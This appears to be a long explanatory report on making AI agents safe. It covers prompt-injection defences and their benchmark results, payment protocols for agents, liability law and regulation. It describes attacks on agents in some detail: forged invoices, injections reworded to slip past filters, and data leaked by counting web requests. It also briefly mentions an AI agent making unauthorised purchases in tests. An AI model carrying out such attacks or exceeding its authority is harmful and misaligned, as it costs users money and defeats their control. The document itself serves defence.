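CapScope limits the actions an agent can take but still lets it choose among them after reading a stranger's text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, removes most of that choice. It uses two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code line by line.

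Suppose the bookkeeper writes "pay the invoice in my inbox". The first model, the planner, sees her request and a description of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```
message = find_latest_email(containing="invoice")
bill = extract(message, fields=["account", "amount"])
pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The interpreter runs the first line, finds the message and labels it with its source. For the second line, it passes the message to another model, the reader, which has no tools and returns an account number and an amount in a fixed format. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the reader can't carry it out, and the planner's program has no line that forwards mail.

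The account number and the amount are both labelled as coming from this email. If the program added a delivery charge to the amount, the total would carry the labels of both numbers. Before the third line runs, the interpreter checks the labels against the policy for the payment tool. That policy might require the account number to match one on the firm's list of suppliers. If the number appears only in the email, the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the bookkeeper. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL can in this way block a payment or message to the wrong recipient even after an attacker has altered the data.

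### A false amount in a real invoice

The policy handles a false account number well because the firm has another source for the right one. A false amount is harder to handle because labels record where a value came from but not whether it is true. Suppose the firm owes the cleaning company $450, but someone has broken into the company's email account and sent an invoice for $495. The planner's program is correct, the account is on the supplier list, and the label correctly records that the amount came from the cleaning company's email, so the firm pays $45 too much.

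A stricter policy could accept amounts only from the user, but then the bookkeeper would have to open the invoice and type the number in, which is most of the work she wanted to avoid. The firm could instead have the interpreter compare the amount with a purchase order or last month's bill. That works for regular suppliers, but a person would still need to check unusual bills.

Filters that look for suspicious text are worse at catching false data than injected instructions. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter called PIGuard on a request to pay a bill. PIGuard removed an injection worded as an instruction. When the researchers rewrote the same attack to look like ordinary billing details, the filter passed it, and the agent paid the attacker.

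CaMeL has other gaps. It treats the user's request as trusted, so a user who pastes in a stranger's text passes that text to the planner. The reader can also produce a misleading summary, which may persuade a person to do what the agent can't. Data can also escape without appearing in any message. Tallam and Miller describe a program that reads a secret number and fetches a web page that many times, so anyone who can count the requests learns the number.

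### Security and usefulness together

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the agent completed 77 per cent of the tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent without it, and no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. With CaMeL, the agent used about 2.8 times as much text, which raises the cost roughly in proportion.

The attacks in AgentDojo are fixed, but a real attacker can adapt. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and others of twelve defences that rely on recognising or resisting malicious text. In previously reported tests, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but attackers who could adapt beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Defences that limit an agent's actions have had much less testing against adaptive attackers.

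Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against prompt injection using a program that rewrote each injection over six rounds, based only on how often earlier versions had succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate of attacks on PIGuard rose from zero to 28.0 per cent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models. DRIFT plans the agent's steps in advance and uses a model to assess any departure from the plan. Adapted attacks succeeded against it 6.4 per cent of the time, and it cut the share of completed tasks by 18 percentage points.

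Progent has a model write rules for each task about which tools the agent may call and with what values, and an ordinary program enforces them. In Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, it reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points, and 7.7 per cent of adapted attacks succeeded on GPT-4o-mini. When Narisetty and colleagues retested Progent with a small open model, attack success fell from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, but task completion also fell, from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Task completion may have fallen further in the retest because the small model also wrote the rules, whereas Ma and colleagues used the stronger GPT-4o to write them.

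Narisetty and colleagues also tried an attack designed to make the rule-writing model loosen its rules. It succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time, less often than the standard attack. They acknowledge that this may be due more to the attack than to Progent, because the wording meant to fool the rule-writing model may also have been less persuasive to the agent.

### Drafts, delays and staged changes

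Some harmful actions will get past every limit, so it helps to leave time to reverse them. For email, the simplest way is to have the agent draft the message and the user send it. Considus' developer works this way most days. Drafts, like incoming mail, should open without loading remote images.

Delaying an agent's emails helps only if someone reviews them before they go out. Some mail programs let a user cancel a message for up to 30 seconds after sending, which is long enough to catch a typo but too short if the agent emails a supplier at 3 a.m. while the user is asleep. Holding the agent's mail until 10 a.m. the next day would give the user a chance to stop it, though urgent replies would need separate approval. The mail service should control the queue so that the agent can't release its own messages early.

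Changes to files are easier to hold back because the agent can work on a copy, as in Zhao's system. The agent can also save snapshots and return to an earlier one within milliseconds. Before the changes reach the original files, the system checks whether anyone else has edited them and can rerun the tests. All 80 attacks in Zhao's evaluation succeeded without these protections and none succeeded with them. When Zhao switched off any one component, the category of attack it guarded against succeeded again. The protections depend on the agent having no other way to edit files or run commands, so users have to disable or redirect the coding tool's usual means of doing so.

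### Backups and logs

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it. That means keeping it under a separate account, with a credential the agent never holds. Some storage services can also block all deletions for a set period, even by the owner.

Backups also need to go back far enough. If a forged email changes an account number in the billing script and the firm notices 40 days later, 30 days of nightly backups will all contain the false number. Restoring the script also doesn't recover money already sent to that account.

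Saltzer and Schroeder noted that a reliable record of a break-in can sometimes replace stronger prevention. For agents, the harness or the outside service should write that record, because an agent's own report may leave things out. A useful entry gives the exact tool call, the credential, any approval, and the source of the text the agent had just read. A bookkeeper could then find every payment made after a particular email arrived. Tallam's design makes the log tamper-evident, so later changes can be detected. A common method is to give each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if an old entry is altered, the code in the next one no longer matches. Detailed logs also put private data in one more place, so they need protection too.

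### A stop control that also revokes credentials

Stopping an agent takes more than stopping its model, because by the time the user notices a problem, the agent may have scheduled a nightly program, queued emails or given work to other agents. A proper stop control would end the model's loop, revoke the agent's credentials and those of any agents it created, and cancel whatever it had scheduled. It would also have to work from outside the conversation, unlike the messages Summer Yue sent to her OpenClaw agent.

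Revoking an agent's access token doesn't always take effect immediately. Some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether anyone has revoked it, which is another reason to keep tokens short-lived. Stopping an agent partway through a payment can also leave it unclear whether the payment went through. Schrock distinguishes an operation that never reached the outside service from one whose outcome is unknown. When the outcome is unknown, someone has to check with the bank before trying again, or the firm may pay twice.

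Less drastic interventions are often enough. Tallam lists six: pausing the agent, escalating to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, and modifying, deferring or rolling back an action. For instance, once the invoice agent has read a confidential contract, the harness could revoke its permission to email outsiders for the rest of the session but let it continue its other work.

### What nobody can undo

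Disclosure is the clearest example of an action that can't be undone. A firm can replace a leaked access key within minutes, but it can't replace its customers' medical details or take back a price list that a competitor has read. Cryptocurrency payments and deletions without a backup are usually permanent too, and a bank transfer is very hard to recover once the recipient has moved the money on.

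Other actions cannot be undone because people respond to them. A supplier may start work after receiving an order, and a customer may cancel a trip after reading a mistaken email. An apology or compensation can help, but neither restores the earlier situation. Backups and stop controls come too late for these actions, so the limit has to apply before the agent acts.

### Do tight limits make a general agent useless?

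People use general agents for jobs whose steps they can't list in advance, and a limit that fixes the steps beforehand defeats that purpose. The best evidence for this objection comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life where the agent discovers some of the necessary steps only along the way. For example, it might find an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. By the paper's count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning. The table shows some of the paper's results with GPT-4o.

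| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL blocked every attack but completed none of the tasks, because its planner had to write the whole program before seeing any of the pages. It might do better in practice, since Li and colleagues told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which CaMeL relies on when a policy blocks a value. But an agent isn't much help if the user has to approve every unexpected step. CaMeL also needs policies written for each set of tools, and Ma and colleagues left it out of their own tests on these tasks because writing them would have taken so much work.

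Designers are trying to make the plan more flexible without giving it up. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a screen. The planner still writes the whole program in advance, but includes loops and branches for what the reader might find on the screen. This handles screens the planner can foresee, such as a login page, but not unexpected ones. ROPE, by contrast, has no fixed plan and blocks an action only if a sensitive value, such as a recipient, came from untrusted text. Ma and colleagues tested defences on Li and colleagues' tasks and found that only ROPE was effective against the fixed attacks without making the agent much less useful. Ma is also ROPE's lead author, so the result needs an independent test.

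Training the model to resist prompt injection reduces its usefulness less but leaves more risk. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, completed 55.0 per cent of Li and colleagues' tasks, while 9.0 per cent of attacks succeeded. That attack success rate might be tolerable for an agent that sorts email, but not for one with full access to a bank account.

The conflict is hardest to avoid when the user tells the agent to follow instructions in someone else's text, as in "do everything on the to-do list at this address". Ma and colleagues' fixed attacks on undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5 per cent of such cases, compared with 43.3 per cent when the user had specified the action and all its details. The higher figure comes from only 24 cases, but the difference makes sense because an agent that will do whatever a page lists will also do what an attacker adds to it.

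The objection is much weaker against limits that don't fix a plan. Backups under a separate account and tamper-evident logs don't restrict what the user can do, and CapScope completed only four fewer repairs than an unrestricted agent. Tallam and Miller suggest varying the checks by action, with light checks on reading, a quick confirmation for some changes to the user's own files, and full checks on payments and outgoing mail.

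Recurring work, such as paying a monthly bill, suits the strictest designs because the steps hardly change and a planner can write them in advance. An errand with unpredictable steps requires giving the agent more freedom, which is easier to accept if it can't pay anyone or write to strangers without approval. One person could use the same agent for both in separate sessions with different credentials, as long as the harness treats any notes carried from the errand session to the payment session as untrusted.

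## How agents are allowed to spend money

Online payment systems assume that the person clicking "buy" is spending their own money. When an agent clicks instead, the system has to establish that the user authorised a purchase, that the user authorised this agent to make it, and that the purchase matches what the user allowed. If the user agreed to a $60 lamp, a $600 lamp fails the last check even though the user and the agent are both genuine. The documentation for AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also raises the question of who is accountable if a payment is fraudulent or wrong.

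### A purchase with ChatGPT Wallet

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots pay online shops by card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet that keeps the real card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. American Express, Mastercard and Visa helped build it. At first, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States could use it.

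The user adds a card to ChatGPT Wallet once, through a secure form outside the chat. The form goes to a payment processor, and OpenAI gets only limited information, such as the card's last four digits, according to *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's help pages and terms. Wallet accepts credit cards but not debit cards.

In OpenAI's launch video, a user asks a dot for a gift costing about $100, and the dot suggests a herb gift set for $59.97 before tax. Once the user agrees, the dot prepares the order on the seller's website and stops before paying. An approval screen shows the item, the $66.30 total, the delivery date and the card. The user approves with a button and passes a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.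 The dot enters the token on the seller's ordinary checkout page, and the charge goes to the real card.

The approval covers only the seller, items, amount, card and delivery details on the screen. If something important changes before payment, the user has to approve again.

Sellers don't have to build anything new to accept the token. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 Instant Checkout sent orders straight to the seller's systems, so each seller had to connect to it directly or through the payment company Stripe. Instant Checkout used a single-use payment credential, which OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes.

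### What Wallet stops and what it misses

Wallet makes card theft much harder. A hijacked dot can't leak the card number because it never receives it, and a thief who breaks into the seller's database finds only the token. The value of a stolen token depends on the limits the network sets, such as restricting it to a single seller or making it expire quickly.

Wallet also prevents silent purchases, but only those made through Wallet. Many shops save customers' cards, and an agent signed in to one of these shops may be able to order with a saved card. A user who wants to approve every purchase therefore has to delete saved cards or keep the agent signed out.

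The approval step offers little protection against a misleading offer. Suppose a misleading web page leads a dot to mistake a cheap copy for the genuine product. The approval screen correctly shows the seller, the listed item and the total, and the user approves. The dot made the mistake earlier, when it chose the product, and a user who approves many purchases may not look closely enough to spot it.

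The user still has the card's usual protections. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) says these cover eligible disputes, for example over a defective item. The seller handles refunds and cancellations, and the card issuer handles disputes.

### Signed mandates

Google launched AP2 in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. AP2 gives sellers and payment companies signed documents, called mandates, that they can check for themselves. A person or program signs each mandate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.

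AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out what happens when the user is present:

1. The seller signs a description of the order, including its price, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent passes the details to an approval screen, which must not rely on a language model.
3. The user signs one mandate for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain a hash of the seller's description, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the item or the price.
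4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandate and gives the agent a credential to pay with.
5. The seller checks the purchase mandate against the order it offered, then takes the payment.

All the checks run in ordinary code, because AP2 counts the shopping agent itself as a potential attacker.

If the user will be away, they sign limits in advance, such as which sellers and items are permitted. The signed limits include the agent's public key, so another program can't use a stolen copy. The agent later signs the purchase with its private key, and the seller and the payment company check that it falls within the limits. AP2 recommends that the permission expire as soon as the task allows.

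A mandate proves what the user signed, which may differ from what they wanted. AP2 doesn't cover how an agent turns a request into a mandate. For example, an agent asked for "the usual printer cartridges" might enter the wrong model. If the user signs without noticing, the seller has strong proof that the user authorised the purchase.

AP2 also relies on the agent to follow the rule that it may not present an advance mandate again until the previous attempt has been rejected. The rule is meant to prevent an agent from using one permission for several purchases, but a hijacked agent could ignore it and present the same mandate to two shops at once. To prevent this, the payment company would need its own record of each mandate's use, as Schrock recommends for payment tokens.

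### Card schemes, stablecoins and refunds

In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce, their own schemes for agents. Both adapt the tokens that card networks already use for payments by phone, so that a token can be specific to one approved agent and carry limits set by the user. American Express has a scheme called Agentic Commerce Experiences, and one of its executives described ChatGPT Wallet as the first product to connect to it (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). AP2 can also work alongside the card networks. PayPal explains that the card issuer learns from a payment mandate that an agent is involved and whether the user was present.

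Programs can also pay each other in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. In x402, a method Coinbase introduced in 2025, a program requests something such as a weather report from a website, and the site replies with a price. The program signs a transfer and repeats the request, and the site delivers the report after verifying the payment. This suits purchases of a few cents, which are too small to justify asking a person to approve them.

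| Method | How the user gives permission | Who can reverse a completed payment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | Approves each purchase | The seller, or the card issuer after a dispute |
| AP2 mandates | Signs each purchase, or limits in advance | Depends on the payment method, since AP2 itself moves no money |
| Card networks' agent schemes | Sets up an agent's token and its limits | The seller, or the card issuer after a dispute |
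| Stablecoin payments | Gives a program a wallet and its key | Usually only the recipient, by sending the money back |

Some stablecoin issuers can freeze coins at a particular address, but that doesn't return them to the payer. The simplest protection is to keep a small balance, because a program with $5 in its wallet can't lose more than $5.

### Delegated spending and its limits

*OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, with limits on spending, categories or time periods. The limits would then have to catch mistakes that a person might have noticed, such as the unauthorised purchases GPT-6 Astra sometimes made in OpenAI's tests.

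A time limit is the easiest to enforce because the permission stops working when it expires. Category limits are less precise. Card networks classify sellers rather than products, so a limit to "groceries" could still let an agent buy gift cards at a supermarket. AP2 can restrict the items themselves, provided the seller describes them accurately.

A limit on how much an agent can spend also limits how much the user can lose. If an agent can spend up to $200 a day and someone stops any misuse after three days, the user can lose at most 3 × $200 = $600. The maximum is higher if the user has several agents or cards with separate limits.

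| Arrangement | Calculation | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with one cap | $200 × 3 days | $600 |
| Two agents, each with its own cap | $200 × 3 × 2 | $1,200 |
| Two agents, each with a separate cap on each of two cards | $200 × 3 × 2 × 2 | $2,400 |

A single cap across all the agents and cards would bring the figure back to $600, but whoever enforces it would need to see all the spending. A card issuer sees only spending on its own cards. OpenAI could add up what a user's dots spend through Wallet, but not what the same person's Muse agent spends elsewhere.

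If a $200 daily cap resets at midnight and the misuse runs from Monday evening to Thursday evening, the agent can spend $200 on each of four dates, or $800 in 72 hours. Capping spending over any 24-hour period avoids this.

Subscriptions can continue after someone stops the agent. If it takes out $200 of monthly subscriptions on each of three days, the renewals will cost $600 a month until someone cancels them. The renewals fall on three different days, so no day's total would exceed the daily cap.

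The three days are also an assumption. A thief who takes $20 a day may go unnoticed for a month and collect $600. A monthly cap would limit this kind of slow theft.

None of the limits OpenAI has mentioned would reliably stop the fraud in the earlier example, in which the invoice agent sent $450 a month to a fake account for the firm's cleaning company. A monthly cleaning bill of that size looks normal. The firm also needs a limit on payees, based on account numbers that the agent can't change.

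### Who bears the loss

Payment law gives customers strong protection against payments they didn't authorise. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. For a consumer's debit card or bank transfer, the limit is $50 if the customer reports the problem within two business days of learning of it, and $500 after that. A customer who doesn't report an unauthorised payment within 60 days of receiving the bank statement that shows it can lose more. In the European Union, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most €50 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The United Kingdom has similar rules with a limit of £35.

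When an agent makes a mistake, the parties may disagree about whether the payment was authorised. Suppose a user asks an agent for running shoes and approves a pair in the wrong size. The user authorised the payment, and the seller delivered what the agent ordered, so the card issuer has little reason to reverse the charge. Consumers in the EU and the UK can usually cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days, with exceptions such as custom-made items. The US has no such general federal right, so buyers there depend on the shop's returns policy.

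Liability is less clear if the user allowed $120 and the agent spent $180. Under US guidance on debit cards, someone who lends their card is liable even if the borrower exceeds their instructions, until the owner tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The guidance is about lending to people such as relatives and co-workers, and it is unsettled whether a bank could apply it to software. The US definition of unauthorised credit card use also excludes use by anyone with "apparent authority", meaning someone who reasonably appeared to have permission.

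Under EU and UK law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the payment provider. A signed limit of $120 would be good evidence that the user had not consented to a $180 payment. If the user had instead given the agent a banking password, the bank would have seen a normal login, and it might argue that sharing the password was gross negligence.

The hardest case is a hijacked agent that pays a fraudster within its limits. The user can argue that they never agreed to the payment, and the bank can argue that the user authorised the agent that made it. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The rule applies when a fraudster deceives a person, and it is unclear whether deceiving that person's agent also counts. It covers very small businesses as well as consumers. US limits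 on losses from bank transfers protect only consumers, so an American firm with an agent that pays invoices would have a weaker claim.

A new section on dots in OpenAI's terms makes users responsible for their agents' actions and payments, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The terms don't remove a customer's legal rights against their bank, but they could make it harder to recover any loss the bank doesn't cover from OpenAI. In a separate assessment, ConductAtlas found no clear division of liability for unwanted agent purchases between AI companies, payment networks and card issuers.

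Signed mandates could help settle some of these disputes. If the user signed a limit of $120 and the seller accepted an order for $180, the records would show that the seller failed to check the limit. The mandates would help much less if the agent bought the wrong shoes for $110. AP2 supplies the evidence, but others must decide who pays.

### Banks and sellers that refuse agents

Some companies don't want to deal with customers' agents. In October, Cohen reported in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (2026) that the brokerage Charles Schwab was blocking agents that tried to log in for its clients. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, argued that when a client gives a chatbot their password, neither the client nor Schwab can fully control what it does. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would also keep outside agents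 out of its systems because of the possible threat to customers. *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (InternetUA, 2026) gives both executives' reasons.

Schwab was blocking dozens of attempts by AI agents a week, and Wurster took that small number as a sign that people were not ready to trust AI with their finances. However, the number includes only the agents that Schwab detected.

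Both companies accept some kinds of agent access. Schwab plans to let outside models connect through the Model Context Protocol to view balances and help with research, but not to transfer money. Chase credit cards work in ChatGPT Wallet once the cardholder approves the connection in Chase's app. In both cases the company can restrict what the agent does, which it can't easily do when the agent has the customer's password.

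United Airlines announced its restrictions two days before Wallet launched. United (2026) said sharing account credentials with an outside assistant could expose sensitive information and lead to unintended purchases, account changes or use of frequent-flyer miles. It also pointed out that a person must confirm at check-in that their bags contain no banned items such as explosives. The ban covers both unauthorised agents that book through travel agencies and those that use United's own website.

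The check-in rule is a good reason to involve the passenger at check-in, but not to stop an agent from booking the flight. Wallet reduces the security concern because the agent no longer needs the card number, although it may still need the password to the customer's United account. The airline may also have commercial reasons. Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) quotes the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt, who thinks United wants to avoid another powerful intermediary and the cost of answering large numbers of automated flight searches.

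Amazon also stops outside agents from buying on its site. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent, and accused it of accessing customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer, and that Amazon wanted to keep showing people ads. A customer can authorize an agent to act for them, but that doesn't settle whether Amazon has to serve it.

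OpenAI's response deals mainly with accidental blocking. Many sellers have defences against bots that buy up scarce goods, and these defences can also reject an agent's legitimate purchase. OpenAI's guide for businesses recommends Web Bot Auth, which lets a website verify a bot's signed requests. OpenAI is also working with companies that screen payments for fraud, so that their systems recognise purchases by agents. A seller can still refuse an honest agent that signs its requests, and the signature makes that agent easier to block. An agent that hides what it is may get through, but the seller can't tell it from a criminal's bot.

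## What laws, standards and safety tests require

Banks and shops decide for themselves whether to allow AI agents, and lawmakers have written few rules specifically for agents. Most of the duties that apply come from general laws on AI, personal data, consumer protection and finance. Some of these duties depend on what people use a system for and some on the data it handles, but very few depend on how autonomously it acts.

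### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers agents, since it defines AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy". Its strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a system usually counts as high-risk because of its use. The listed uses include choosing between job applicants, assessing people's credit and grading students. The list does not include paying a firm's suppliers, even if the agent works unattended and can empty the firm's account. If the same agent starts ranking job applications that arrive by email, it probably becomes high-risk.

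Article 14 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting. A firm that uses the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The Act doesn't require approval of every action, and having people approve actions without reading the requests would be a poor way to comply.

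These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but during the year the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents, whatever their customers do with the models. Since August 2026, companies have also had to make sure that people dealing directly with an AI system know they are doing so, unless that is obvious. This covers cases such as an agent haggling with a stranger on Facebook Marketplace.

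The Act's list of uses fits a general agent badly. The agent's maker can't know in advance what customers will ask for, and a customer may not notice that a new request has moved the agent into a regulated category. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, argue that the Act fails to consider agents because it predates their spread, but that reading of the law goes too far.

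### Singapore and the United States

Singapore published a governance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends that organisations assess and limit the risks before deployment, make named people accountable, apply technical controls, and give users the information they need to use the agent responsibly. An organisation would first restrict the agent's tools and data, then decide which actions, such as irreversible ones, need a person's approval. The framework also recommends checking whether that approval still works, because people come to trust automated systems too readily. It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

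In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes standards and guidance that companies mostly adopt by choice. In January 2026 it asked for evidence on securing agents, and in February it launched a programme of agent standards. A companion paper on identity covered how a service can recognise an agent, establish whose authority it has, and link each logged action to the agent and the person behind it. A service can do none of these if the agent signs in with its owner's password. A NIST experiment published in January 2025 also showed why a fixed security test can mislead, as new attacks raised the rate at which testers hijacked one agent from 11 to 81 per cent.

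US banks have long followed Federal Reserve guidance on the risks of the models they use, but Liu and colleagues point out that the guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI.

### Data-protection regulators

Data-protection law applies when a company handles personal data, so it covers an agent that reads email, whatever its level of autonomy. In October, Richard Nevinson of the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

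Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, said in the regulator's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that it had already told Meta that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which lets the ICO examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops.

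On 2 December, the ICO announced a similar arrangement with OpenAI for dots. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* compares the two statements and finds that neither includes a reporting schedule or a list of what would count as a problem. The ICO hasn't declared either product compliant. The schemes may still alert it to problems before it receives complaints, but outsiders have little way to judge whether the schemes work.

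The UK ICO has asked AI agent firms for evidence by November 20, and their answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The ICO asked about controls including isolated sessions, tamper-evident logs and six-part identifiers for agents, Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*. Security researchers also recommend these controls.

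Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many large technology companies on behalf of the whole EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) reports that several companies had planned to train their models on private messages obtained through agents but have now promised not to. The regulator called such training a serious intrusion that breaks EU data-protection law, and warned that it would enforce the promises if necessary.

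The Data Protection Commission was also concerned about people who write to an agent's user. Someone who emails a friend probably doesn't know that the friend's agent will read the message. A confirmation policy doesn't help, because the agent asks its user for permission, not the sender.

*UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when Muse launched, Britain's competition and financial regulators also issued statements on consumer law and on agents that carry out financial tasks. The table shows what triggers the main rules.

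| Rule or guidance | What triggers it | Does autonomy matter? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight | A listed high-risk use or regulated product | Yes, in deciding how much oversight is enough | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | The model's capability | Only as part of the risks to test | Yes |
| EU and UK data-protection law | Handling personal data | It can affect which safeguards are adequate | Yes |
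| Singapore's framework | An organisation deploying an agent | Yes, as one factor in the risk | No |
| NIST's agent work | An organisation choosing to adopt it | Depends on the guidance | No |

### Four practical frameworks

Security frameworks give firms more immediate, practical guidance than these laws do. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software flaws, published a list of ten risks for AI agents. The list covers hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, compromised components, unexpected code execution and poisoned memory. It also includes insecure messages between agents, failures that spread from one agent to another, users' misplaced trust, and rogue agents.

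The frameworks differ in how they apply to the forged email from the fraudster posing as a cleaning company. OWASP's list helps the firm recognise the email as an attempt to hijack the agent's goal, and the altered billing script as misuse of a tool. It doesn't specify how much autonomy the firm should allow the agent.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief divides the defences among the parties. The model developer trains the agent to resist the email, while the firm limits permissions and keeps logs. The harness maker can monitor and block actions that pass through the harness. The bank, as an outside service, may be able to detect how far the agent's authority extends. This division helps identify defences that each party has left to another, but the brief sets no minimum requirement for any party.

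The Cloud Security Alliance offers two tools. Reavis's grid would limit an agent's autonomy separately for payments and code. The Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment rates a system on how critical and autonomous it is, what it can access and how far damage could spread. A firm could use the assessment to decide which agents need attention first, and the grid to set their limits.

TrustX ARC, Liu and colleagues' framework from the Responsible AI Institute, comes closest to giving a single answer. The user scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and separately picks one of Feng's five autonomy levels. The framework then assigns one of three risk tiers, each with suggested controls.

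### An agent with email, payments and code in the ARC framework

In its riskier form, the small firm's agent handles the invoice mailbox, pays bills of up to $500 without asking, maintains the billing script and keeps notes between sessions. Reasonable scores would be as follows.

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | It acts alone, but the bookkeeper can step in |
| Decision scope | 2 | Its decisions cover one business function |
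| Temporal coupling | 2 | One step can affect later ones |
| Action authority | 3 | It can complete payments |
| System reach | 3 | It uses outside email and banking services |
| Blast radius | 2 | Damage falls mainly on one department and its suppliers |
| Persistence | 3 | It has long-term memory |
| Reversibility | 3 | Nobody can recall a sent email |
| Control authority | 1 | It doesn't supervise other agents |
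| Data sensitivity | 2 | It reads confidential business records |
| Aggregation risk | 3 | Information can build up across sessions |
| Data egress paths | 3 | It can send data out through several tools |

The total is 29, for an average of about 2.4. The agent is in Tier 3, the highest, because a single score of 3 is enough. The suggested controls for that tier include third-party validation. The examples for the lower tiers are also sensible here: audit logs, limits on the model's behaviour, closer monitoring and a kill switch. The firm should repeat the assessment if the agent gets a new tool.

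Liu and colleagues use the highest score so that lower scores can't offset one serious danger. They also use the average to separate low risk from medium, but it has no effect under the published rule. Tier 1 requires every score to be 1, so the average must also be 1. One score of 2 is enough for Tier 2, and an average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score above 1. The tier is therefore the highest score, unless the autonomy level raises it.

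This makes the framework cautious but imprecise. If the bookkeeper approved every payment, the firm would be much safer, but the agent would still be in Tier 3 because of its memory and outside connections. A read-only summariser with long-term memory would also be in Tier 3, even if it scored 1 on everything else. For a small firm, an outside validation could also cost more than the agent could lose under a payment limit. The twelve individual scores are therefore more useful than the tier, because the firm can use each 3 to find something it could restrict.

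### What a safety test has to cover

Agent developers largely choose their own tests. An assistant that drafts replies for a person to send can be tested mostly by checking each output. As an agent acts for longer with less supervision, the test also has to cover its history, its environment and how it behaves when its user is absent.

Safety tests cover single actions best. OpenAI tests whether its models ask before making a purchase or sending a sensitive message, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish how often injected instructions succeed. Anthropic's clean result for Opus 5 in the browser is evidence about how well the agent resists such an attack, but not about whether it would stay within its authority during a week of errands.

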